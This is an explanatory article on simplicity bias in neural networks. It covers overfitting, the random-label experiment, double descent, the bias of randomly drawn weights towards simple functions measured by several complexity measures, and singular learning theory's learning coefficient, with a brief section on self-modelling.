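# Simplicity bias in neural networks: generalisation and self-modelling

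## Why large networks were expected to overfit

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to produce simple input-output functions more often than complex ones. Researchers study it mainly because it may explain how very large networks, which have enough parameters to memorise their training data, still predict well on new data. It is also relevant to the newer question of whether a network would come to represent its own states or dispositions without anyone training it to.

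A neural network takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic units to produce an output, such as the label "dog". Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Once the weights are set, the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

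Training is a search for weights that give a low error. An algorithm, usually some variant of stochastic gradient descent, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on a few examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The error that remains on the training examples is the training error. The test error is measured on examples not used in training. It is the error that matters in practice, and a network generalises well when it is low.

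Overfitting occurs when a model's close fit to the training data makes it less accurate on new data. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) points out that people often use the word loosely, to mean both the close fit and the poor predictions that supposedly follow from it. A function that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating function, whether or not it predicts new data well.

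### The classical expectation

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical account of when learning from examples works, starts from the model class, which is the set of all functions a learner could end up with. Straight lines form a small class. A line that passes close to a thousand measurements is good evidence of a real trend, because hardly any set of a thousand measurements allows such a line. When a class is flexible enough to fit any set of points, a close fit provides no such evidence, because the class could fit random data equally well.

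*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this intuition. Theorists measure the flexibility of a class of functions by its capacity. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and for modern networks the resulting bounds are so loose that they don't rule out any error rate.

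Statisticians concluded from this that they should choose a class of intermediate size, since one that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits accidents of the sample. Test error plotted against capacity should therefore form a U. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Physicists have a similar warning. In a commentary for the University of Oxford, Ard Louis retells how Enrico Fermi dismissed a calculation by Freeman Dyson that had four free parameters. Fermi recalled that John von Neumann used to say he could fit an elephant with four.

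The textbook warning is stronger than the theorem. A very large class comes without a guarantee, but a learner may succeed without one.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this expectation directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship". The labels now had no relation to the images, so a network could reach a low training error only by memorising. They trained several standard networks on this data with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

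| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

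The networks memorised all or nearly all of the random labels, then scored about 10 per cent on new images, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. When trained on true labels, the same networks fitted the training data just as closely but predicted new images far better than chance. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted its settings for the task.

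The classical account could be defended by arguing that nominal capacity is irrelevant because gradient descent may reach only a small and simple part of what the architecture could express, but Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the random-label result rules this out. If the functions within reach formed a class of low capacity, training error would have to be a fair guide to test error. Random labels cannot be predicted, so training error would have been high, but it was low.

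Regularisers, the techniques practitioners use to restrain fitting, do not explain generalisation either. With weight decay and random cropping, the small Inception network reached 89.05 per cent on the true labels, about three points more than without them. That gain is useful but far too small to be the reason the network generalises.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples that consist of *d* numbers each. The CIFAR-10 training set has 3,072 colour values per image, so about 103,000 weights are enough to memorise its labels, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

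Other models can also fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Belkin and colleagues trained models of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve and peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every example. At that point the classifier had no predictive ability. Test error then fell again as models grew, eventually dropping below its lowest value before the threshold, a pattern now known as double descent. They propose that larger models improve because a larger class contains more functions that fit every example, including smoother ones. In a toy case with ten data points, a model with 40 random features and one with 4,000 both pass through all ten, but the larger one draws a smoother curve. The scaled overall size of its coefficients is about 159, compared with 695 for the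 smaller model. Theorists can derive the double-descent curve for linear regression and similar models, but a complete theory for deep networks is still missing, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of this was new. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reproduces the behaviour with a polynomial of order 150 and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Given points on a straight line, the model returns a straight line, because the higher terms increase the penalty without improving the fit. Given pure noise, it uses the higher terms and fits the noise. Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking, and that older bounds, which weight functions by how probable they are in advance instead of counting how many the class contains, already cover this case. The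 disagreement is more about novelty than substance, since on both accounts the size of the class does not determine how well a learner predicts, and something must select among the functions that fit.

### Several functions, one training set

To illustrate the selection problem, suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the outputs are single bits. The training data covers six of the eight possible inputs, from 000 to 101 in numerical order, with the correct outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. It leaves out 110 and 111, so four functions fit it without error.

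| Rule | Output for 110 | Output for 111 | All eight outputs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | 0 | 1 | 01010101 |
| Copy the last bit, but output 0 if the first two bits are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 01010100 |
| Copy the last bit, but output 1 if the first two bits are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 01010111 |
| Copy the last bit, but reverse it if the first two bits are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 01010110 |

All four functions fit the training data equally well. A learner that picks one at random will be right on half of the unseen inputs on average, which is no better than chance. The number of functions that fit grows rapidly with the number of unseen inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses strings of seven bits, which give 128 possible inputs, and trains on 64 of them. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit the training data,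 and a learner with no preference among them again predicts at chance.

Networks predict above chance on new data, so something must lead them to learn some of the functions that fit their training data rather than others. This is called inductive bias, and the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights can all contribute to it. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network and the fully connected network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights, and both fit the true training labels perfectly. But their inductive biases led them to different functions, and the Inception network classifies 85.75 per cent of new images correctly while the fully connected network classifies 52.39 per cent.

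Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that this comparison combines. Practitioners want to know why one network outperforms another. The older question is why either network does better than guessing, as even the weaker one does, with 52 per cent being five times the chance rate. The statistician Leo Breiman raised this question in 1995 when he asked why heavily overparameterised networks do not overfit. Simplicity bias is a proposed answer to Breiman's question, and it need not explain the gap between two good architectures.

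### Measuring simplicity

Most people would choose the first rule in the example as the simplest, but a theory needs a definition of "simplest" that doesn't depend on taste. One candidate is the size of the weights, though Zhang and colleagues found it a poor guide to test error. When they fitted handwritten digits exactly with the smallest possible coefficients, the coefficients had a norm of 220 and the test error was 1.2 per cent. After they preprocessed the images, the norm of the exact fit rose to 390, but the test error halved. Work on simplicity bias therefore mostly measures the complexity of the function itself, written as a string of outputs like those in the last column above.

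Compare two strings of sixteen bits:

- 0101010101010101
- 0110100010111001

Both strings contain eight ones, so a measure that only counts ones and zeros, such as entropy, gives them the same value. Kolmogorov complexity is instead the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program ("print 01 eight times") generates the repetitive string, while the irregular one seems to need a program that contains the whole string. The difference is slight at sixteen bits, but at a million bits the program for the repetitive string is hardly any longer, and the program for an irregular string is about a million bits long. Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant, and Sterkenburg and colleagues base an objection on this dependence. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

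Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. The repetitive string yields three words: 0, 1 and the rest, which only continues the pattern. The irregular one yields seven: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and a leftover 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words in both reading directions, take the average and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 4 here. The two strings then score 12 and 28. (Strings of all zeros or all ones get the logarithm alone.) Because the measure detects little besides repetition, it would be high for the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them.

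Simple strings are rare. According to Louis's commentary for the University of Oxford, the number of strings with Kolmogorov complexity *K* grows as 2 to the power *K*, so half of all strings of a given length compress by at most one bit and three quarters by at most two. Similarly, nearly all the functions that fit a training set are complex, and a learner would need a strong bias towards simplicity to find one of the few simple ones.

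We can express that preference with probabilities. The prior probability of a function is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. The posterior is its probability given the training data. Functions that contradict a training example have a posterior probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. For each function *f* that fits the training set *S*, P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*), where P(*S*) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit.

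Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four rules in the example have prior probabilities of 6, 2, 1 and 1 per cent. Only these four fit the data, so their posterior probabilities are 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The first rule's lead comes entirely from the prior, because all four fit the data equally well. If the prior of real networks strongly favours simple functions, as measurements on random weights indicate, then so does the posterior. Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, however, so experiments are needed to test whether its results match this posterior.

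### Three senses of self-modelling

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states or dispositions, which it uses to predict, control or report them. Researchers use the term for abilities that have different requirements and need different tests.

A network can predict its own activations, the values its internal units take for a given input. Engineers can train it to do this by adding a self-modelling objective, a term in the training loss that rewards accurate prediction of the network's own states or behaviour. The test is numerical and does not involve language.

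A language model may also describe its own learned dispositions. If training has taught it to prefer risky bets, it might correctly describe itself as risk-taking. Researchers can check this description by comparing it with the bets the model makes. A match does not show that the model observed anything inside itself, because it could be repeating something it learned about models of its kind.

Detecting one's own current internal state is more demanding, because the report has to depend on what is happening inside the system at that moment. To test for this, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. A system could have any one of these abilities and lack the others.

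A bias towards simple functions may also affect whether a network learns a model of itself, since it influences which of the functions that fit the training data the network learns. If a task depends in many places on the system's own behaviour, as when an agent must anticipate the results of its future moves, one reusable representation of that behaviour might give a shorter overall description than a separate rule for each situation. The bias would then favour networks that contain this representation. But a self-model also adds to the description, so where the training data never depend on the system's own states, the simplest function that fits them would not include one. Self-modelling can also make a network simpler, because a network trained to predict its own activations can lower its loss by making them easier to predict.

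## How random weights favour simple functions

Researchers can estimate the prior probability of a function without training the network. They repeatedly draw the weights at random and record which function the network computes. For a very small network, they can calculate the exact probabilities by hand.

Let Θ be the set of all weight settings a network can have, and F the set of all functions it can express. Valle Pérez and colleagues define the parameter-function map as

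M: Θ → F, θ ↦ *f*_θ

where *f*_θ is the function the network computes when its weights are θ. The map takes in weight settings, not images or bit strings, and its outputs are whole functions. Many weight settings produce the same function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper, write the prior as an integral:

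P(*f*) = ∫ 1[*f*_θ = *f*] *p*(θ) dθ

Here *p*(θ) is the probability density of the weights θ, and the bracketed term is 1 if those weights compute *f* and 0 otherwise. P(*f*) is therefore the volume of weight space that computes *f*, with likelier settings counting for more.

### A threshold unit with two inputs

The smallest useful example is a single threshold unit, or perceptron, with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term, which is a constant that many units add to this sum and is unrelated to inductive bias. Suppose the two weights are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve.

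The input 00 always gives 0. The output for 01 depends only on the sign of *w*₂, and the output for 10 only on the sign of *w*₁. If both weights are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, the input 11 also gives 1 and the unit computes OR. If both are negative, the unit always outputs 0. In the remaining half, the signs differ, and the weight with the larger absolute value determines the output for 11. Either weight is equally likely to be the larger, so the four functions that result have a probability of one eighth each.

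| Weights | Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Inputs sent to 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Always 0 | 0000 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *w*₁ positive, *w*₂ negative and larger | *x*₁ and not *x*₂ | 0010 | 1 | 1/8 |
| *w*₂ positive, *w*₁ negative and larger | *x*₂ and not *x*₁ | 0100 | 1 | 1/8 |
| *w*₁ positive and larger, *w*₂ negative | Copy *x*₁ | 0011 | 2 | 1/8 |
| *w*₂ positive and larger, *w*₁ negative | Copy *x*₂ | 0101 | 2 | 1/8 |
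| Both positive | OR | 0111 | 3 | 1/4 |

The unit cannot compute the other ten of the sixteen functions of two bits. Eight of those send 00 to 1. The remaining two are AND, which would need two non-positive weights with a positive sum, and exclusive OR, which would need two positive weights with a non-positive sum.

The table's last two columns show that the unit outputs 1 for 0, 1, 2 or 3 input patterns with probability 1/4 each. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) generalise this result in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They prove that for a unit with *n* binary inputs and no bias term, the number of input patterns that give 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, if flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged.

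Their proof fixes the absolute values of the weights first and then chooses the signs. All 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, and each produces a different count. With two weights, where *w*₁ is larger in absolute value, the patterns − −, − +, + − and + + give counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights therefore need not come from the same distribution. If *w*₁ were always larger in absolute value than *w*₂, the unit would copy *x*₁ a quarter of the time and never copy *x*₂, but each count would still have probability 1/4.

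The counts are equally likely, but some are shared by many more functions than others, so the functions have very unequal probabilities. With seven inputs there are 128 possible input strings. Only one function sends none of them to 1, so it has a probability of 1/128. Seven of the functions that the unit can compute send exactly one string to 1, so each has an average probability of 1/896. Far more functions send about half of the strings to 1, and each of these has a tiny probability. The unit is therefore biased towards functions with low entropy, whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1.

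Low-entropy functions are also simple, because a short rule can list their few exceptions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues show that a function of *n* bits with *t* exceptions needs at most *nt* − 1 logical connectives (ANDs and ORs), or 20 for three exceptions among the 128 strings of seven bits. A random threshold unit computes a function with three exceptions or fewer with probability 7/128, or 5.5 per cent. For a function picked uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻³³.

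Random weights also favour simple functions among those that send the same number of strings to 1. A function that copies one input sends exactly half of the strings to 1, as many irregular functions do. With five inputs and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a function that copies a given input is about three times as likely as the average function that sends half of the strings to 1. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, it is about ten times as likely.

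However, the bias does not follow every notion of simplicity. With two inputs, OR is twice as likely as copying one input, even though most people would call copying simpler because it requires no logical operation and ignores the other input. The gap widens as inputs are added. With seven inputs and uniformly distributed weights, the OR of all seven has probability 1/128, while copying the last input has probability 1/645,120. OR only requires all the weights to be positive. To copy an input, the unit needs a positive weight on that input and negative weights on the other six, and the positive weight must be larger in magnitude than the other six combined.

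The preference for lopsided functions also depends on the unit's bias term and on how the inputs are coded. A bias term of large typical size strengthens the preference, until the unit almost always gives the same output for every input. Coding the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 removes the preference. Every input string then has an opposite that reverses the sign of the sum, so the unit must send exactly half of the strings to 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found no other exception in the systems they examined, and in this one the preference returned when they added layers.

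### From complexity to a limit on probability

Direct calculation soon becomes impractical for larger networks. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) instead gives an argument that needs very little information about the system. It applies to any map from inputs to outputs that meets a few conditions, and it starts from a result in algorithmic information theory, the study of how long a program must be to produce an object.

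Suppose someone writes a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of *L* bits then has probability 2⁻ᴸ. The shortest program for an output *x* has K(*x*) bits, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, so *x* has a probability of at least 2^(−K(*x*)). Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all the longer programs together raise this probability by at most a constant factor. This result, the coding theorem, implies that simple outputs are exponentially more likely than complex ones.

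The theorem assumes a universal computer, one that can run any program. A neural network's parameter-function map is much more limited, so Dingle and colleagues derive a weaker version for such maps in four steps.

1. Take a map *g* whose set of possible inputs has a size fixed by a number *n*. A short program that has *g* and *n* can apply the map to every input and list each output with its probability.
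2. Given this list, a standard coding method assigns every output a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(*x*) bits, so likelier outputs get shorter codewords. An output produced by one input in 1,024, for example, gets 11 bits.
3. The codeword and the short program together reproduce the output. For someone who already has *g* and *n*, the complexity of *x* therefore exceeds the codeword's length by at most a constant, and so P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−K(*x* | *g*, *n*) + constant).
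4. If the map itself has a short description, having it hardly shortens the description of a complex output. The conditional complexity K(*x* | *g*, *n*) is then close to the ordinary complexity K(*x*).

To obtain a formula they can test, Dingle and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. For the functions of a neural network, the result is

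P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where K now stands for the approximation. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function, and *a* is positive. (Dingle and colleagues write the second constant with a minus sign, which only changes its value.) The right-hand side is a ceiling on probability that falls exponentially as complexity rises. Steps 1 to 4 are mathematics, but the replacement of K is an assumption, and its justification is that the formula fits real systems.

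One such system is RNA folding, where the inputs are sequences of 55 chemical letters and the outputs are folded shapes. Dingle and colleagues estimated *a* by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the complexity of the most complex one. For RNA this gave 0.32, so the ceiling halves for about every three units of added complexity. The sampled probabilities followed the predicted ceiling closely. The formula also worked for a model of the biological clock, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plants.

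### When the bound applies

The derivation requires a map that is simple to describe, because an arbitrarily complex map could assign a high probability to any output, even the most irregular. There must also be many more inputs than outputs, because otherwise the probabilities could differ only slightly. Dingle and colleagues add three further conditions. The number of outputs must be large, which rules out the two-input unit with its six functions. The map must be nonlinear, since linear maps do not favour any output. Finally, it must be possible to estimate the complexity of most outputs with a compression method, which would not be the case for a map that mainly produced stretches of the digits of π.

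Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions. The instructions for the parameter-function map are short: read in the weights, place them in the architecture, and compute the output for every input. Their length grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the number of binary inputs, while a typical function of *n* bits takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. Large networks also have many weight settings for each function. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the compression condition the least understood, but they found no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

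Dingle and colleagues showed that a complex map can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. They filled a 32 by 32 matrix with random entries of −1 and +1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and converted each resulting number to 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced under 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but the likely outputs were no simpler than the others. The matrix's 1,024 random entries contain far more information than a 32-bit output, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues built matrices by repeating one row, shifted by one place each time, simplicity bias appeared, but only if the first row was simple.

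This result doesn't count against simplicity bias in neural networks, even though the matrix looks like one network layer. The matrix stays fixed while the input string varies, whereas the parameter-function map describes what happens when the weights themselves vary within a fixed architecture.

The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple, but it does not prove that a map is biased. As Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, a map that produced every function equally often would also satisfy the bound. Evidence that neural networks are biased has to come from theorems, such as the one on threshold units, or from sampling.

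The bound is only an upper limit, so it also allows simple functions to be rare. The full coding theorem has a lower limit that rules this out for universal computers. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that many limited maps have simple outputs with probabilities far below the upper limit, and that these outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so the total probability of these outputs is small. According to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), there is still no complete account of which maps show simplicity bias.

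### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for simplicity bias in a network small enough that the same functions would recur in a sample. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network has 2,001 adjustable numbers, including bias terms. Each function can be written as 128 bits, one output for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

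They then drew weights at random and counted how often each function appeared. The largest sample contained 10¹⁰ weight settings, and samples for other weight distributions contained 10⁷. Many functions recurred, some very often. If all functions were equally likely, even the largest sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats, since the expected number of matching pairs is about 10⁻¹⁹. Changing the weight distribution between bell curves and uniform distributions of several widths had very little effect on the results.

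When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies followed a version of Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. (The law is best known from the frequencies of words in a language.) For a function of rank *r* the formula is

P(*r*) = 1 / (*r* ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of possible functions. With *N* = 2¹²⁸, ln *N* is about 88.7, so the most common function should have a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the tenth most common about 0.11 per cent. The formula has no adjustable constants, because the requirement that all the probabilities add up to one fixes its only number. It still matched the measured curve closely.

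Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but this figure depends on the formula holding down to the rarest function. The lowest frequency measurable in a sample of 10¹⁰ is 10⁻¹⁰, so the experiment covers at most ten orders of magnitude directly and the rest is extrapolation. If the formula holds throughout, the 2⁶⁴ most likely functions account for half of the total probability, though they make up only about one in 2 × 10¹⁹ of all functions.

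Results from a single threshold unit give some support for this extrapolation. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues fitted a similar curve to a sample from a seven-input unit with a bias term and used it to predict how many functions the unit can compute. Their prediction was 7.63 × 10⁹, which is 91 per cent of the known number. But probability fell more slowly with rank in the single unit than in the deeper network, and for a five-input unit, where they could find every function, the rarest ones did not fit the curve. The exact figure of 39 is therefore uncertain, although the bias is very large even within the range that the samples cover.

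The 2018 paper then compares probability with complexity, using a sample of 10⁸ weight settings. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the maximum probability at each level of complexity fell roughly as the bound predicts. The researchers left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸ even if the true probability is far lower.

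### Whether the choice of measure matters

A result that held only for Lempel-Ziv complexity would say little about simplicity in general. The Lempel-Ziv value even depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function itself, although the effect is negligible for numerical order. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four other measures:

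- Entropy depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones among the outputs.
- Boolean complexity is the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function.
- Generalisation complexity is the fraction of one-bit changes to the input that alter the output, plus the same fraction for two-bit changes.
- The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs for which at least one single-bit change alters the output.

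Probability fell as complexity rose on all of these measures. The measures correlated with one another, but they can still differ on individual functions. The following table applies the definitions to three functions of seven inputs.

| Function | Boolean complexity | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Generalisation complexity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
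| OR of all seven inputs | 6 | 0.07 | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Copy the last input | 0 | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 1 |

Copying the last input has the lowest possible Boolean complexity but the highest possible entropy and critical sample ratio. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low because its outputs alternate between 0 and 1. The threshold unit's bias towards OR over copying therefore conflicts with Boolean complexity but agrees with the other four measures.

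Valle Pérez and colleagues consider entropy the weakest of the five complexity measures. When they trained networks on functions that all had maximum entropy, the test error still varied and was higher for functions with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. They leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

### A convolutional network and 1,000 photographs

Seven-bit inputs are very different from photographs, so the 2018 paper also tests a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. The researchers took 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and treated a function as a list of binary labels for those images. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists, about 10³⁰¹, so no sample would be large enough for counting repeats.

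They estimated the probabilities from theory instead. If a network's layers are extremely wide and its weights are random, its raw outputs for any fixed set of images follow a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian process). They could calculate the shape of this curve from the architecture and the distribution of the weights, then use a further approximation to convert it into the probability of a given list of labels. They drew 250 random weight settings, recorded the labels that each produced, and estimated the probability of each list this way. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, here the fraction of images whose label changes when the image is altered slightly.

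Lists with higher probability had a lower critical sample ratio, with a strong correlation. This evidence is weaker than that from the Boolean experiment because it uses 250 points, only one measure of complexity, and estimated probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the Gaussian process on a case small enough for counting, with ten images of handwritten digits and a fully connected network. Across 10⁷ random weight settings, the frequencies of the label lists agreed closely with those from the Gaussian process, although the network's layers were only 784 units wide. The further approximation was less accurate and appeared to overestimate probabilities.

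### The research programme after 2018

Theorists already knew that random weights define a prior over functions, an idea that *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces to earlier work on Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks. The 2018 paper linked this prior to complexity and began a research programme that continues. Louis, a co-author, distinguishes two hypotheses in the paper. The first is that the parameter-function map is exponentially biased towards simple functions and that this bias helps networks generalise. The second is that the map is the main source of inductive bias in trained networks and the training algorithm is only a secondary one. Random sampling can test whether the bias in the first hypothesis exists, but testing the second requires experiments on training.

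Later work has replaced some of the sampling evidence with proofs. Besides their theorem on threshold units, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that adding a layer to an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms never raises the average entropy of its functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had seen a related pattern in samples of 10⁶ weight settings, where going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, because the network could express more, but going from two to eight shifted the distribution towards simpler ones. Louis also cites a proof that random ReLU networks with binary inputs compute functions that are much less sensitive to input changes than randomly chosen functions are.

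Each complex function is individually rare, but there are so many of them that random weights could still produce complex functions more often than simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this with 10⁸ random weight settings for a ten-layer network with the same seven binary inputs, using tanh, an S-shaped curve, in place of ReLU. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely, because as complexity increased, the number of functions grew about as fast as the probability of each one fell.

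The same network lost much of its bias when the weights were larger. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that random weights mostly produced those. In ReLU networks, the bias barely changed with the size of the weights.

Simplicity bias therefore depends on the architecture and on the distribution of the weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Teney and colleagues that most of an untrained network's weight space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often but not always low. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other researchers have since designed units that bias a network towards complex functions. According to Louis, deep tanh networks with large enough weights approach a state in which all functions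 are equally likely. Dingle and colleagues' upper bound on a function's probability still holds there, but the probabilities of simple functions are far below it.

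## Why some functions fill more of the weight space

Randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce some functions because those functions leave more of the weights free. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, the unit does not affect the output, so its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. In a network with four hidden units, a function that needs only three leaves the fourth unit's incoming weights free, while a function that needs all four constrains the weights of every unit. Degeneracy is the mathematical term for this freedom to change the weights without changing the function.

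A spare unit can also duplicate another one. If the third and fourth units have the same incoming weights, their activations are always equal, and the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then have the same effect as 0.2 and 0.8.

Some degeneracy is common to all functions, so it gives none of them an advantage. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight never changes the function, and neither does swapping two units along with all their weights. A function gains an advantage when its weights can also vary in ways that other functions don't allow. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit can add a kink. If two neighbouring pieces line up, there is no kink between them, and the point where the unit would have bent the graph can move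 along the straight stretch without changing its shape. Functions with few kinks therefore leave more weights free.

### The learning coefficient

Standard statistical theory does not cover such models. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *31*), the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that the standard theory assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, and that even a tiny change to a parameter changes the model's predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that break these assumptions. His theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as examples come in, rather than a network trained by gradient descent.

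Murfet sets out the central formula in the discussion under Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Without its smaller terms, it is

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The formula applies to a region of weight space around one solution, and its symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of training examples.
- *L* is the average loss per example at the solution. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output.
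- λ is the learning coefficient, which measures the effective number of weights near the solution.
- *F* is the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the region's posterior probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all regions. A region with lower free energy is more probable.

Without degeneracy, λ is half the number of weights. In general, it measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Let V(*t*) be the volume of weights whose expected loss is within *t* of the minimum. For small *t*, V(*t*) is roughly proportional to *t* to the power λ. Halving *t* therefore divides the volume by about 2 to the power λ, so specifying a good enough setting of the weights takes about λ more bits.

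Suppose a single hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs, and has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. To compute a particular non-zero function, the products of the outgoing weight with each incoming weight must match ten target values, so λ is 10/2 = 5. To output zero for every input, only the outgoing weight has to be zero, so λ is 1/2. Halving the permitted error leaves 1/32 of the volume for the non-zero function and about 71 per cent for the zero function.

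Suppose two solutions, A and B, have equal loss, but λ is 10 for A and 12 for B. The *nL* terms cancel, so if we ignore the constant terms, the odds in favour of A are *n*^(12 − 10), or *n*². The last column of the table gives the odds if B's loss is lower by 0.01 per example.

| Training examples | Odds of A over B, equal loss | Odds of A over B, B's loss lower by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,679 |
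| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ |

If A and B have equal loss, the learner's preference for the one with the lower λ keeps growing as data accumulate. But if B fits even slightly better, the learner eventually prefers B, because *nL* grows faster than log *n*. In this example, it switches from A to B at about 1,460 examples.

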